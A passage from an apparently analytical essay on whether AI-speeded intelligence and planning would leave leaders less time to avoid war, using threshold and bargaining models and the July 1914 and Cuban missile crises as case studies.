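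A real attack might land while leaders wait. On these numbers, waiting is better if the chance that a real attack would land before the check is complete is below about 42 per cent. Suppose a real attack is equally likely to land at any moment in the next 30 minutes and the check takes 20. The chance is then two-thirds, so leaders strike without checking. If AI cuts the check to 10 minutes without making it less reliable, the chance falls to one-third and they do better to wait. If the rival then halves the time its attack takes, leaving 15 minutes, the chance returns to two-thirds.

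Here faster analysis helps leaders hold back, because it leaves time for a check that would otherwise come too late. The benefit is greatest if the check is independent. If the second system uses the same satellite feed as the first and makes the same mistakes, its agreement adds no information, and the estimate should stay at 32 per cent. Leaders who mistake that agreement for independent confirmation will raise their estimate to 81 per cent. If their threshold for striking is 40 per cent, they will strike when they should have held back. This could easily happen in a government where several agencies build their briefings on the same data or the same model.

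The error rates would not be known very well either. Michael Horowitz says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would have to train a system for detecting missile attacks on simulated data, because there is no large set of data from real ones. If the system raised false alarms 20 per cent of the time instead of 10, one warning would raise the estimate to only 19 per cent, and leaders with either threshold ought to wait. A briefing that gave the 32 per cent figure without its assumptions would lead the more nervous government to go to war.

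### When no peace agreement can hold

The threshold model leaves out negotiation, although governments in a crisis can usually offer each other something. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments would ever fail to find a deal, since war destroys things that both could have kept. One of his answers concerns the first-strike advantage.

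Two states, A and B, dispute something that they can divide, such as territory, and A's share is *x*. If A attacks first it wins with probability *p*f, and if B attacks first A wins with the lower probability *p*s. War costs them *c*A and *c*B, measured as fractions of the value of the whole prize. A will keep the peace only if its share is worth more than attacking, so *x* must be greater than *p*f − *c*A. B will keep the peace only if A's share is less than *p*s + *c*B. No share satisfies both when

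*p*f − *p*s > *c*A + *c*B

that is, when the first-strike advantage in the probability of winning exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war.

Suppose two equally matched states are in a dispute, and war would cost each of them 15 per cent of the prize. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning from 40 to 60 per cent, the advantage is 20 points, which is less than the combined costs of 30. Any division that gives each state between 45 and 55 per cent will hold. If AI-guided surveillance and faster planning raise the attacker's chance to 70 per cent and cut the defender's to 30, the advantage grows to 40 points. Each state can then expect 55 per cent from attacking first, and no division can give both that much. Both know that an even split would be much better than the 35 per cent each would get if they attacked at the same moment on equal terms, but neither can trust the other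 to keep to it.

More time for talks would not help in that case, because there is no workable deal to find. Fearon thought this extreme case unrealistic. He noted that even in 1914 leaders did not think the advantage of striking first made every agreement worthless, and they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He considered it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of workable deals, which makes other causes of war harder to overcome, especially each side's incentive to bluff about its strength and resolve. In the example, negotiators could settle anywhere between 35 and 65 per cent without a first-strike advantage, but a 20-point advantage leaves them only a third of that range. Time matters here because they would probably need longer to find a settlement, while their generals were warning them against delay.

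Military technology that favours attackers does not always have this effect. Fearon showed that if it only reduces the costs of attacking, the range of deals both sides would accept narrows but does not disappear. If it makes total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, states that care mainly about survival may become more cautious. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, builds on another of Fearon's models and argues that a greater advantage for the attacker can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions. So even if military AI favours the attacker, that alone does not establish that it makes war more likely.

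Powell (2006) treats the first-strike problem as one of several in which large, rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to break down. Another is preventive war, where a state that sees no attack coming now attacks because it expects to be weaker later. A government that feared a rival's AI would put it permanently behind might choose war after months of careful discussion. Fearon thought preventive motives were more common than pre-emptive ones. In preventive wars, shorter deliberation would not be the main way AI did harm.

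### How often fear of attack starts a war

If the advantage of striking first often caused wars, many wars would be pre-emptive. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three pre-emptive wars among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* puts the two kinds together at 19 to 33 per cent of 79 major wars since Napoleon, with a best estimate of 29 per cent. Most of the difference between the two counts probably comes from including preventive wars, which states start when no attack is imminent.

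Leaders took time to decide even in Reiter's cases. Schelling had used Israel to illustrate the problem in *Arms and Influence*, a year before the 1967 war. Its army consisted mostly of reservists, whom the country could not keep away from their jobs for long, and its borders were close. Once it mobilised, it would have to choose between attacking and trying to negotiate for both armies to go home. Israel faced roughly that choice in 1967, but about three weeks passed between Egypt's move into Sinai in mid-May and the attack on 5 June. In late May the Israeli cabinet split over whether to strike and decided to wait. China's leaders debated for about two weeks in October 1950 before sending troops into Korea. In October 1973, with only hours of warning, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, rejected a pre-emptive air strike, partly because she feared losing American support.

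Meir's decision points to a disadvantage of striking first that is easy to leave out of F. The state may lose allies, and it has to explain the decision to its own public. Better software for finding targets does not reduce that disadvantage.

Defenders of the theory can reply that a crisis may be unstable without ending in pre-emption. In the threshold model, lowering the threshold from 40 to 20 per cent has no visible effect until a false alarm or a sudden move pushes leaders' estimate of the chance of attack above 20 per cent. Leaders may also behave more carefully because they know the situation is unstable. Schelling's example was a canoe, which can be safer than a rowboat if its passengers sit still for fear of tipping it over. Governments also spent heavily on submarines and hardened silos because they took the theory seriously, so the small number of wars may partly reflect its influence.

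The reply is sound, but it makes the theory hard to test, since peace is then only weak evidence against it. Reiter's count is still useful to a leader reading a warning, because if states have very rarely attacked out of fear, the starting estimate should be low and one alarm should seldom be enough. At a starting estimate of 1 in 10,000, the alarm in the example would raise the estimated chance of attack to less than 1 in 1,000. The count doesn't show how nuclear-armed governments with minutes to decide would behave, because none of the three wars began that way.

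### Whether governments trust their own forces

AI's effect on a nuclear crisis may depend on how secure a government felt before adopting it. Horowitz argues that the less confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A government that expects to lose its missiles or leaders in a first strike has a reason to accept a machine's errors in return for speed, and in theory might automate early warning entirely. A government whose submarines would survive could still retaliate, so it has little to gain from doing either.

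Horowitz also describes how AI could destroy the confidence his argument relies on. Drones could follow mobile missile launchers for long periods while software combined their video with other intelligence almost immediately. Sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could report when a missile submarine passed. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean has tried to train software to track submarines better than people do. A government that believes its rival can do these things may feel pressure to use its weapons before it loses them, whether or not the tracking works.

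But he argues that armed forces want their systems to work, test them thoroughly and find machine learning hard to certify, which slows its adoption wherever mistakes would be catastrophic. He concedes that the evidence on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems is "nascent", so his claim is a prediction. If it is right, signs of risky automation should appear first in states with small or exposed arsenals. The prediction concerns nuclear systems and may not apply to a cabinet's use of AI briefings.

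Ben Zala thinks that a debate confined to AI in nuclear systems is too narrow. In the outline for a 2023 ANU seminar, *Should AI Stay or Should AI Go?*, he considers AI alongside the growing importance of strategic non-nuclear weapons. These are conventional weapons that can threaten nuclear forces or blunt retaliation, such as accurate long-range missiles, missile defences and systems for hunting submarines. The threshold formula helps explain why the combination matters. A conventional missile is useless against a launcher that has driven away, so software that finds the launcher makes the missile far more valuable. A leader who would never order a nuclear first strike might also consider a conventional one, because F looks less terrible if it doesn't mean using nuclear weapons first. The target state could not easily tell whether incoming missiles were meant for its nuclear forces or an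 ordinary air base.

Zala also wants governments to distinguish between the risks that AI poses, and argues that they could use AI to restabilise relations between nuclear-armed states. Based on the models, software might do this by supplying the independent check in time, or by helping a state hide and move its launchers. Better-protected launchers would also reassure the rival, because a government that expects its weapons to survive has less need to fire them early. But better image analysis could also help a state searching for launchers, and nobody can yet say whether it will benefit the states hiding launchers or those looking for them more.

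### What the models leave out about leaders

All of these models treat a government as one person with settled preferences, but Schelling wrote that a government's quick decision may depend on who is in the room, which studies the staff have finished and how forcefully particular advisers speak. He considered a committee whose members have different thresholds for attacking and decide by vote. A small rise in fear then makes a majority for attack slightly more likely, so the risk can grow gradually instead of jumping from zero to certainty. Faster staff work would make the decision depend less on which studies are finished, but it might also hurry the meeting so that a doubter misses it.

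People under pressure also don't calculate as the formula requires. Horowitz, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, expects speed to push leaders from slower, deliberate reasoning towards quick, intuitive judgement. Ellsberg allowed for impulsive or badly coordinated decisions, and described his framework as at most "a machine for asking useful questions". He also listed political events that could change the answer without any change in weapons. A government that faces an uprising at home or a humiliating retreat abroad values peace less. If H falls from 0 to −20 in the first example, the threshold drops from 40 to 25 per cent.

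The starting estimate of the chance of attack is the hardest number to supply, and leaders argue about it more than about sensors. One adviser may think a rival is only trying to look tough and put the chance at 1 per cent. Another, who remembers an earlier betrayal, may put it at 20 per cent. After the same alarm from the same system, the first should raise the estimate to 8 per cent and the second to 69 per cent.

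## July 1914: mobilisation timetables and the time left for diplomacy

Crisis-stability theorists took many of their ideas from the July 1914 crisis, in which Europe went from an assassination to a general war in 37 days. Many people have since blamed the railways for leaving leaders too little time to prevent the war. If they are right, 1914 is the closest precedent for the fear that AI will also leave leaders too little time. Historians can work out from the records, sometimes to the minute, when a government learned something and when it acted.

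### From the assassination to Britain's entry

On 28 June a Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. The next day Austria-Hungary's chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, demanded mobilisation against Serbia, but the foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, would not agree to move so fast. Historian Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, describes the slow weeks that followed. On 5 July an envoy asked Berlin for support, and the Kaiser promised it the same day, even if the result was war with Russia. On 7 July ministers in Vienna agreed to provoke a war by sending Serbia demands it was almost certain to refuse. Only the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, objected. They settled the text on 14 July.

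Austria-Hungary's leaders then waited nine days before delivering the ultimatum. Many soldiers were away on harvest leave, and the French president, Raymond Poincaré, was about to visit the tsar in St Petersburg. Berchtold, the foreign minister, didn't want the two men to be together when the news broke. Austria-Hungary's envoy delivered the ultimatum in Belgrade at 6 p.m. on 23 July, as Poincaré was starting his voyage home. Serbia had 48 hours to reply, and the envoy had orders to break off relations whatever the answer.

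After that, governments had days, and then hours, to negotiate. Russia's ministers met on 24 July, decided to ask Vienna for more time, and the next day approved secret preparations for mobilisation. Serbia accepted nearly all the demands on 25 July, but Austria-Hungary rejected the reply and declared war on 28 July. On 29 July the tsar approved general mobilisation, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and ordered partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary instead. On 30 July he approved general mobilisation again.

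Germany replied on 31 July with two ultimatums. Russia had 12 hours to stop its preparations, and France had 18 to say whether it would stay neutral. France and Germany both ordered mobilisation on the afternoon of 1 August, and Germany declared war on Russia that evening. On 2 August German troops entered Luxembourg, and Berlin gave Belgium 12 hours to let the German army through. Germany declared war on France on 3 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August. That day the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, sent a demand that Germany respect Belgian neutrality, with a deadline about nine hours later. Britain went to war at 11 p.m.

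| Government | Starting point | Decision | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary | Assassination, 28 June | Ultimatum delivered, 23 July | 25 days |
| Germany | Vienna's request, 5 July | Promise of full support | About a day |
| Serbia | Ultimatum, 23 July | Reply, 25 July | 2 days |
| Russia | News of the ultimatum, 24 July | General mobilisation, 30 July | 6 days |
| France | Poincaré's return, 29 July | Mobilisation, 1 August | 3 days |
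| Germany | Russian mobilisation confirmed, 31 July | Mobilisation, 1 August | 29 hours |
| Britain | News of the ultimatum, 24 July | War, 4 August | 11 days |

Austria-Hungary, which began the crisis, took the longest and left the others very little time. Its leaders deliberated in secret for most of the 25 days before its ultimatum, while the other capitals waited to see what they would do. An ultimatum lets one government take its time and then set a deadline for the others. Germany's promise of support on 5 July was quick, but no deadline or railway timetable forced the Kaiser to hurry. The historian Dominic Lieven, whom Mombauer quotes, calls that promise "the single most decisive moment in Europe's descent into war".

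### Why a Russian call-up mattered in Berlin

The continental armies kept only part of their strength in uniform in peacetime. Mobilisation called up the reservists and could multiply an army's size in about two weeks. It needed railways because millions of men, with their horses and guns, had to reach the right places in the right order. A double-track line could carry 12 trains a day in 1870 and 60 on the eve of the First World War, according to figures from the historian Martin van Creveld that Derrick cites in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for Britain's National Archives.

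Germany's General Staff revised its military timetable every year. According to *Railroads During Mobilization-4*, a history of the German system, the first trains took reservists and equipment to their units, and later ones took the completed units to the frontier. Trains left every 20 minutes on double-track lines and every 40 on single-track ones. They averaged only 30 kilometres an hour because the planners wanted slack in case of breakdowns. According to *Railroads During Mobilization-5*, civilian traffic stopped on the third day of mobilisation, and the first wave of transports peaked between the third and fifth days.

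Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and could not match both at once, so its planners meant to exploit the difference in how quickly the two could mobilise. According to 1914-1918-online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014), Russia had 13 rail lines to its western borders, while Germany and Austria-Hungary had 32. Russia needed a month or more to gather its armies, at least twice as long as they did. The German plan, named after former chief of staff Alfred von Schlieffen, was to send most of the army west to defeat France in six weeks, then back across Germany to face the Russians.

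Every day that Russia mobilised before Germany did shortened the six weeks Germany expected to have to defeat France. Russia's secret preparations began on 26 July, and Germany's first day of mobilisation was 2 August. The preparations fell well short of full mobilisation, so Germany did not lose the whole week, but on 28 July its chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, was complaining that Germany's position was getting worse daily. Austria-Hungary had a similar worry. Its railway experts estimated that its troops would fall behind from the 15th day, because Russia could send 260 trains a day to the Austrian front against Austria-Hungary's 153, as Rauchensteiner writes in *The First World War*.

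German mobilisation also differed from the others because, once it began, Germany had to attack a neutral country almost immediately or give up its plan. Its advance through Belgium depended on taking the fortress and railway junction of Liège before the Belgians could prepare its defences, so the timetable sent six brigades there in the first days, before they had reached war strength. Russian leaders, by contrast, insisted that their mobilisation did not make war unavoidable, since an army could gather inside its own borders and stay there. France kept its troops ten kilometres back from the frontier so that nobody would start a war by accident.

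### What the telegraph did to diplomacy

The telegraph made a 48-hour ultimatum practical. Belgrade could consult St Petersburg, more than a thousand miles away, before the deadline, whereas a letter and its reply would have taken several days. Vienna could therefore set a short limit and still appear to be giving Serbia a chance to answer. Historians have argued that the prospect of Russian support encouraged Serbia to refuse some of the demands.

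But leaders did not all have equal access to the telegraph. Poincaré was on a ship until 29 July, which left the French government without effective leadership in the week when Russia most needed a considered answer from its ally. Vienna had chosen the date of its ultimatum to Serbia for that reason.

Military orders also travelled by telegraph, and rivals discovered them much later. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) works out the delays. Russia ordered general mobilisation at 6 p.m. on 30 July. Rumours reached Berlin late that night and reliable confirmation at 11.45 the next morning, and Germany ordered preliminary measures at 1 p.m. The Germans therefore took nearly 18 hours to confirm what Russia had done and just over one more to decide how to respond.

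Intelligence fusion could have cut most of the 18 hours Germany took to confirm Russia's mobilisation order. German leaders probably would not have used the extra time to reflect, because they had been waiting for that order. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Russia to mobilise first so that Germans would see the war as defensive. With earlier confirmation, Germany would probably have acted earlier, leaving even less time for the last attempts at mediation.

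Better intelligence might have slowed the decisions to mobilise in St Petersburg and Paris. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, wanted to mobilise partly because he feared that Germany could do so in secret. Austria-Hungary had mobilised on Russia's border in 1912 without Russia noticing. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, received a dispatch that his ambassador in Berlin had sent on 21 July and that had mysteriously taken a week to arrive. He concluded from it that the Germans must have been preparing for at least seven days. Van Evera calculates that mobilising first could have gained a government at most two to four days, because its rivals noticed most secret measures within 18 hours. If ministers had known this, they would have had less reason to hurry.

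### The case that the timetables took over

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Derrick quotes, wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". In his view, plans had to be completed once they had started, because nobody could improvise new ones for millions of men. The most popular version of this idea is Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), in which heads of state try to back away from war but cannot because of military schedules.

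The events of 1 August fit this account well. That afternoon, just after Germany had ordered mobilisation, a telegram from its ambassador in London suggested that Britain might stay neutral and keep France out of the war. The Kaiser told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that it could not be done. In 1913 the General Staff had stopped updating its plan for a war against Russia alone. The Kaiser did halt the division that was about to occupy Luxembourg's railways, but by late evening it was clear that the ambassador had misunderstood, and the advance resumed.

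Van Evera thinks beliefs explain more than railways do. Generals and politicians across Europe were convinced that attackers had the advantage, although machine guns, barbed wire and recent wars all suggested otherwise. If conquest is easy, a small head start can decide a war, so officials measured delay in days or hours. Joffre told the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day's delay. Bethmann thought falling behind Russia could expose Germany's eastern provinces. A Russian general warned Sazonov that Russia might lose the war before it was ready to fight.

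In the terms of Ellsberg's formula, these men greatly overestimated what moving first would gain them, which lowered their threshold for acting. But Van Evera calls the war pre-emptive only "in some modest measure", and says that the belief in attack did its damage in combination with the reservist system and the belief that a country could mobilise in secret. He also found that one senior general, the Prussian war minister Erich von Falkenhayn, was less worried. Falkenhayn seemed to think that Germany could safely mobilise two or three days after Russia, since it would still finish sooner.

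### The evidence that leaders chose the risk

Leaders ignored the timetables when they had a political reason to. Bethmann held back German mobilisation so that Russia would be blamed, and the war ministry was indignant about the lost day. The French cabinet, despite Joffre's calculations about delay, put off mobilisation until it had reliable news of German moves, because it wanted British support. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, although its railways could not get the army ready to fight until about 12 August. Its ministers could have used those two weeks to negotiate, but they did not want to.

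The same powers, with much the same railways and war plans, had come through the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913 without fighting each other. During the first crisis, Austria-Hungary secretly mobilised on the Russian border, and no war followed. Mombauer argues that 1914 was different because some leaders did not want to avoid war. Ministers in Vienna thought a purely diplomatic success worthless. Many German leaders believed that within a few years Russia would be too strong to beat, and Moltke had been saying "the sooner the better" since 1912. Bethmann later admitted that it had been "in a certain sense" a preventive war, which leaders can choose even when they are not short of time.

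In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg questions whether military schedules overwhelmed the politicians. He argues that Russia's ministers knew their secret preparations could provoke Germany, since they would hardly have hidden them otherwise. Germany had also warned Russia on 29 July that even a partial mobilisation would lead it to mobilise. This evidence suggests that the politicians understood the risk quite well. Van Evera's evidence partly supports this and partly complicates it, because Sazonov seems to have believed that even general mobilisation could stay secret. The morning after it was ordered, the German ambassador astonished the foreign ministry by walking in with one of the red mobilisation posters.

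Trachtenberg also objects that people who say mobilisation cut diplomacy short assume that diplomacy was already under way. Until 29 July, the German government backed Vienna because it thought Russia was bluffing. Bethmann changed course only when he learned that Russia had ordered partial mobilisation, and at 3 a.m. on 30 July he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. Russia's partial mobilisation had therefore made the talks serious. Trachtenberg grants that its general mobilisation then stopped a process that might have led to an agreement, and he thinks the outcome could easily have been different. But he rejects the view that politicians were losing control to their generals.

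His critics in the same forum blame the war even more on governments' choices. Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement, so the dispute over who mobilised first distracts from what each government wanted. If Copeland is right, more time would not have changed Germany's decision. Bethmann's message of 30 July is some evidence against his argument, though it came late and Germany's generals were meanwhile urging Vienna to mobilise.

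Time pressure probably did not cause the war by itself. Austria-Hungary and Germany had made the most important choices by 14 July, without any hurry. Time pressure made those choices harder to undo in the last five days, but the evidence does not support Taylor beyond that.

### Borrowing 1914 for AI

Military officials have used 1914 to argue for more speed. In 2020 Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told an online forum that his worries started with the battlefields of August 1914, according to Breaking Defense's *JAIC Chief Asks*. Cavalry with lances charged machine guns there because their commanders had not understood industrial technology. He said an army that plans by hand against an enemy using AI would be the modern equivalent. He recalled briefing commanders from day-old charts that no longer showed what the enemy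 was doing, and he wanted to reduce such friction so that US forces could act faster than their opponents.

Groen's argument is reasonable for an army already at war, but it doesn't address how the army came to be at war. In July 1914 the general staffs were the most eager to act faster than their opponents, and their urgency made the crisis harder to stop. A defence ministry can take both lessons seriously, but software it buys to help it act faster in war will also be running during the next crisis.

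In *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, the historian Francis Gavin is cautious about using 1914 either way. He compares railways with cyber weapons and finds the analogy "at best, an imperfect fit". Anyone could see a railway, count its trains and work out where they were going, whereas cyber capabilities are hidden and can change from day to day. He also warns against studying a technology in isolation from the political quarrels that lead to war. He accepts, though, that railways shortened the time for decisions and that institutions failed to keep up. Allies knew little of each other's plans, and ministers and generals in the same government knew little of each other's. AI planning software resembles cyber weapons more than railways in that rivals can't measure it.

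The comparison with decision support is closer on how far plans interlock and whether leaders can reverse them than on speed, which seems to have mattered less in 1914. In 1913 the German railway planners had begun a new timetable with trains running at 40 kilometres an hour instead of 30. Had it been ready, the Kaiser would still have had no plan for sending the army east alone. Software that generates options might have supplied one. After the war a former head of the General Staff's railway section published a book arguing that the staff could have redirected the army east, even with the planning methods of the time. But Moltke's staff had dropped the eastern plan on purpose, because they assumed that war with Russia meant war with France. Software that worked from the same assumption would not have offered an eastern plan either.

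War plans interlock when one side's precaution triggers the other side's plan. Russia's preparations required few resources, and Russia thought they were easy to reverse, but they reduced the time margin on which Germany's only plan depended. AI could link plans in the same way, without anyone intending it, if a system recommended a matching step whenever a rival's readiness rose. Before a crisis, officials could ask Phua's questions about every step their software can recommend, especially whether they could reverse it and whether it commits them. The attack on Liège, for example, was irreversible and committed Germany to war.

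Trachtenberg also notes that Russia moved too quickly with its army while Britain moved too slowly with its diplomacy. No government gave much thought to how a settlement could satisfy Austria-Hungary and keep Serbia sovereign. On 31 July Grey finally offered to support any reasonable German proposal and to stand aside if France and Russia refused it. Luigi Albertini, author of a major history of the crisis, thought the offer came six or seven days too late and had probably not been drafted when Berlin heard that Russia had mobilised. Quicker staff work in the Foreign Office might have helped on 25 July, if the cabinet had been willing to use it. If governments buy AI for their general staffs and leave their diplomats to work at the old pace, they will widen this gap between military and diplomatic speed.

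## The Cuban missile crisis: what thirteen days allowed

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile bases in Cuba. He announced his response on 22 October, and on 28 October Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Many people cite the crisis as proof that extra time can keep a government from starting a war. Historians can check that claim unusually well because Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings. According to Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, no other participant knew about the tapes, except possibly his brother Robert, the attorney general.

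### From an air strike to a blockade

Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told him at 8.45 a.m. on 16 October that photographs from a U-2 spy plane showed missile sites. Three hours later the president met the advisers later known as the ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, saw two choices, a quick strike or a build-up of pressure that would let Khrushchev back down. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to destroy the missiles without warning. Kennedy ended by saying "We're certainly going to do number one", meaning an air strike on the missiles, according to the transcript published as JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962* (1996). He left open only whether to bomb more widely or invade as well.

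The advisers were already considering a blockade by the evening of 16 October. In *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, Naftali and Zelikow transcribe the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, outlining a blockade combined with open surveillance, though he said it had major defects. He also complained that nobody had thought through what would happen after a strike, and asked for the options and their consequences on paper. The number of people who preferred a blockade changed over the following days.

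In *Thirteen Days* (1969), Robert Kennedy recalls that McNamara had become the blockade's strongest advocate by Wednesday 17 October and that most of the group supported it by Thursday night. When they took the recommendation to the president, his questions unsettled them again, and some advisers switched from supporting an air attack to supporting no action. On Friday the Joint Chiefs unanimously called for an attack.

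Naftali and Zelikow (2001), in *The Presidential Recordings*, reconstruct the rest of that Friday. Bundy had decided during a sleepless night that a strike was necessary, and Taylor, the CIA director John McCone, the treasury secretary Douglas Dillon and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson agreed with him. Rusk then split the advisers into groups to write detailed versions of the rival plans, and each group criticised the other's paper. Government lawyers explained that a blockade needed no declaration of war, and that the Organization of American States could authorise it. By evening, people from both camps were moving towards a tougher version of the blockade, which would serve as a warning and be followed by a strike if Khrushchev did not give way.

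Kennedy chose the blockade on Saturday 20 October and ordered the armed forces to be ready to bomb the missile sites by the following Monday or Tuesday. Historians differ on when he had made up his own mind. According to History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)*, he told the Joint Chiefs his decision on Friday morning rather than consulting them. But Bundy recorded that, minutes after that meeting, Kennedy asked him to keep the air strike open as an option. Kennedy therefore took between three and five days to decide.

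Meanwhile, the military case for a strike weakened. On the first day, Taylor hoped that the first wave would destroy the "vast majority" of the missiles. On 20 October, McNamara estimated that a strike would destroy two-thirds at best. The next day, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Taylor said a strike could destroy 90 per cent of the missiles the Americans had found. Those were probably no more than 60 per cent of the missiles on the island, so the strike would probably destroy no more than about 54 per cent of the total. In Ellsberg's terms, the staff's work had lowered the value of striking first.

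### What the Kennedys said about a shorter crisis

John and Robert Kennedy both later said that a quick decision would have been worse. In a television interview on 17 December 1962 (American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*, 1962), the president doubted that they would have "chosen as prudently as we finally did" with only a day to decide. Robert Kennedy wrote that a decision in 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks".

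Both men had an interest in saying that the week mattered. President Kennedy was defending a policy that several members of Congress had opposed, two months after it had succeeded. Robert Kennedy was a leading politician when he wrote his memoir, which presents him as a steady opponent of a surprise attack. The tapes show that he was less settled. On the first evening he said that if war was coming, perhaps they should "get it over with, and take our losses", and he wondered aloud whether the government could find a pretext, such as sinking a ship. On 20 October he was still calling this the last chance to destroy Castro and the missiles, although by then he favoured starting with a blockade. Despite the memoir's omissions, his change of mind is evidence for its main point that the week mattered.

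The tapes also confirm that the president leaned towards a strike on the first day, but they can't show that he would have ordered one. McNamara and Rusk were already raising doubts, and a president facing a real 24-hour limit might have listened to them sooner. Kennedy also said in the interview that when he showed the photographs to congressional leaders on 22 October, several wanted a different course, and he thought they would have reached his conclusion if they had spent five days on it. They may also have spoken more boldly because they didn't have to give the order.

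Officials had planned the 1961 Bay of Pigs landing of Cuban exiles for about a year before President Kennedy approved it, and it still failed. Kennedy said his advisers had been unanimous and wrong. Robert Kennedy concluded that a president needs people who disagree as well as time. In 1962 the president stayed away from some meetings because advisers tend to recommend what they think a president wants to hear. They could debate without him only because he had days to decide.

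### Where the time came from

Kennedy had time largely because his intelligence agencies found the missiles before they were ready. A U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and Kennedy had the analysts' conclusion on the morning of 16 October. Slower analysis would have left him fewer days to deliberate, so in this case faster intelligence gave leaders more time to think.

The larger delay came earlier. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), no U-2 photographed Cuba between 29 August and 14 October, partly because of bad weather and partly because officials did not want to provoke fire from the new anti-aircraft missiles there. Software that read photographs in minutes could have saved about a day of those six weeks, and software that combined other sources might have saved more. During September, agents and refugees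 sent in a few accurate reports of missiles among many false ones, and analysts were still checking them when the photographs arrived.

US officials did not know how soon the missiles would be ready. On 16 October a CIA officer told Kennedy that they could be fully operational within two weeks, and one perhaps much sooner. That same morning, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16*, a defence intelligence officer told the Joint Chiefs that an all-out effort could make them ready in 24 hours.

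| Date | What advisers heard about the missiles | Where most advice pointed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Ready within two weeks, or 24 hours with an all-out effort | Air strike |
| 17–18 October | Ready within a week | Blockade, with many doubts |
| 20 October | Eight ready to fire, according to the briefing notes, or sixteen, according to the minutes | Blockade, with a strike in reserve |
| 21 October | Eight to twelve ready, at 2½ to 4 hours' notice | Blockade, with a strike in reserve |

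On the first morning, McNamara insisted that any air strike must come before the missiles were operational. By 20 October some of them were, so his deadline had passed while the advisers were arguing. The delay may have prevented a strike by making it too dangerous, rather than by improving the advisers' judgement. The danger can't be the whole explanation, though, because Taylor and the Joint Chiefs still wanted to attack and the president kept the option ready. Waiting did close off a choice, or at least made it more dangerous, and Kennedy accepted this, remarking on 20 October that they might one day wish they had acted earlier.

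Slow military staff work also gave Kennedy and his advisers time to deliberate. On the first evening, McNamara said that new photographs would arrive on Wednesday night, interpreters would study them on Thursday, planners would turn them into target folders for the pilots on Friday, and the aircraft could strike on Saturday. That morning he had said that the air force could attack within hours if it had to, but nobody wanted to do so at such short notice. Kennedy therefore had no good strike option during the first two days, when he most favoured one.

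The government also kept the discovery secret. McNamara guessed on the first day that the secret would last about a week. Bundy suggested describing the meetings as "intensive budget review sessions", and Kennedy continued his campaign trips. On 18 October he met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who assured him that the Soviet Union was sending Cuba only defensive arms. Kennedy did not reveal what he knew. A government could rely less on such secrecy today, now that companies sell satellite photographs to the public.

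Secrecy gave the advisers time but kept other people out of the discussion. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) records that the British prime minister's reaction arrived on the afternoon of 22 October, hours before the announcement. Kennedy said it contained the best argument for taking no action, but by then he had made his decision and wanted arguments for it.

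Six days of discussion did not correct the Americans' most serious mistakes. On 20 October McCone admitted that he did not know whether nuclear warheads had reached Cuba, and McNamara estimated that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel there. Russian officials and archives later showed that the Soviet force numbered about 42,000 and that the warheads had arrived early in October, including about a hundred for short-range weapons that could have hit an invading army. No photograph showed the warheads, so studying the photographs for longer would not have revealed them.

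### The dangers of the second week

The blockade also gave Khrushchev time. The Saturday Evening Post (1962), which interviewed ExComm members, reported that Kennedy was determined to let him think before the US Navy stopped a Soviet ship. But the blockade did not remove the missiles already in Cuba. On 26 October Kennedy told the ExComm that "we're not going to get them out with the quarantine", his government's word for the blockade. He saw two options, trading them away or going in to remove them (tape in Miller Center, *Executive Committee Meeting of the National Security Council*, 2023).

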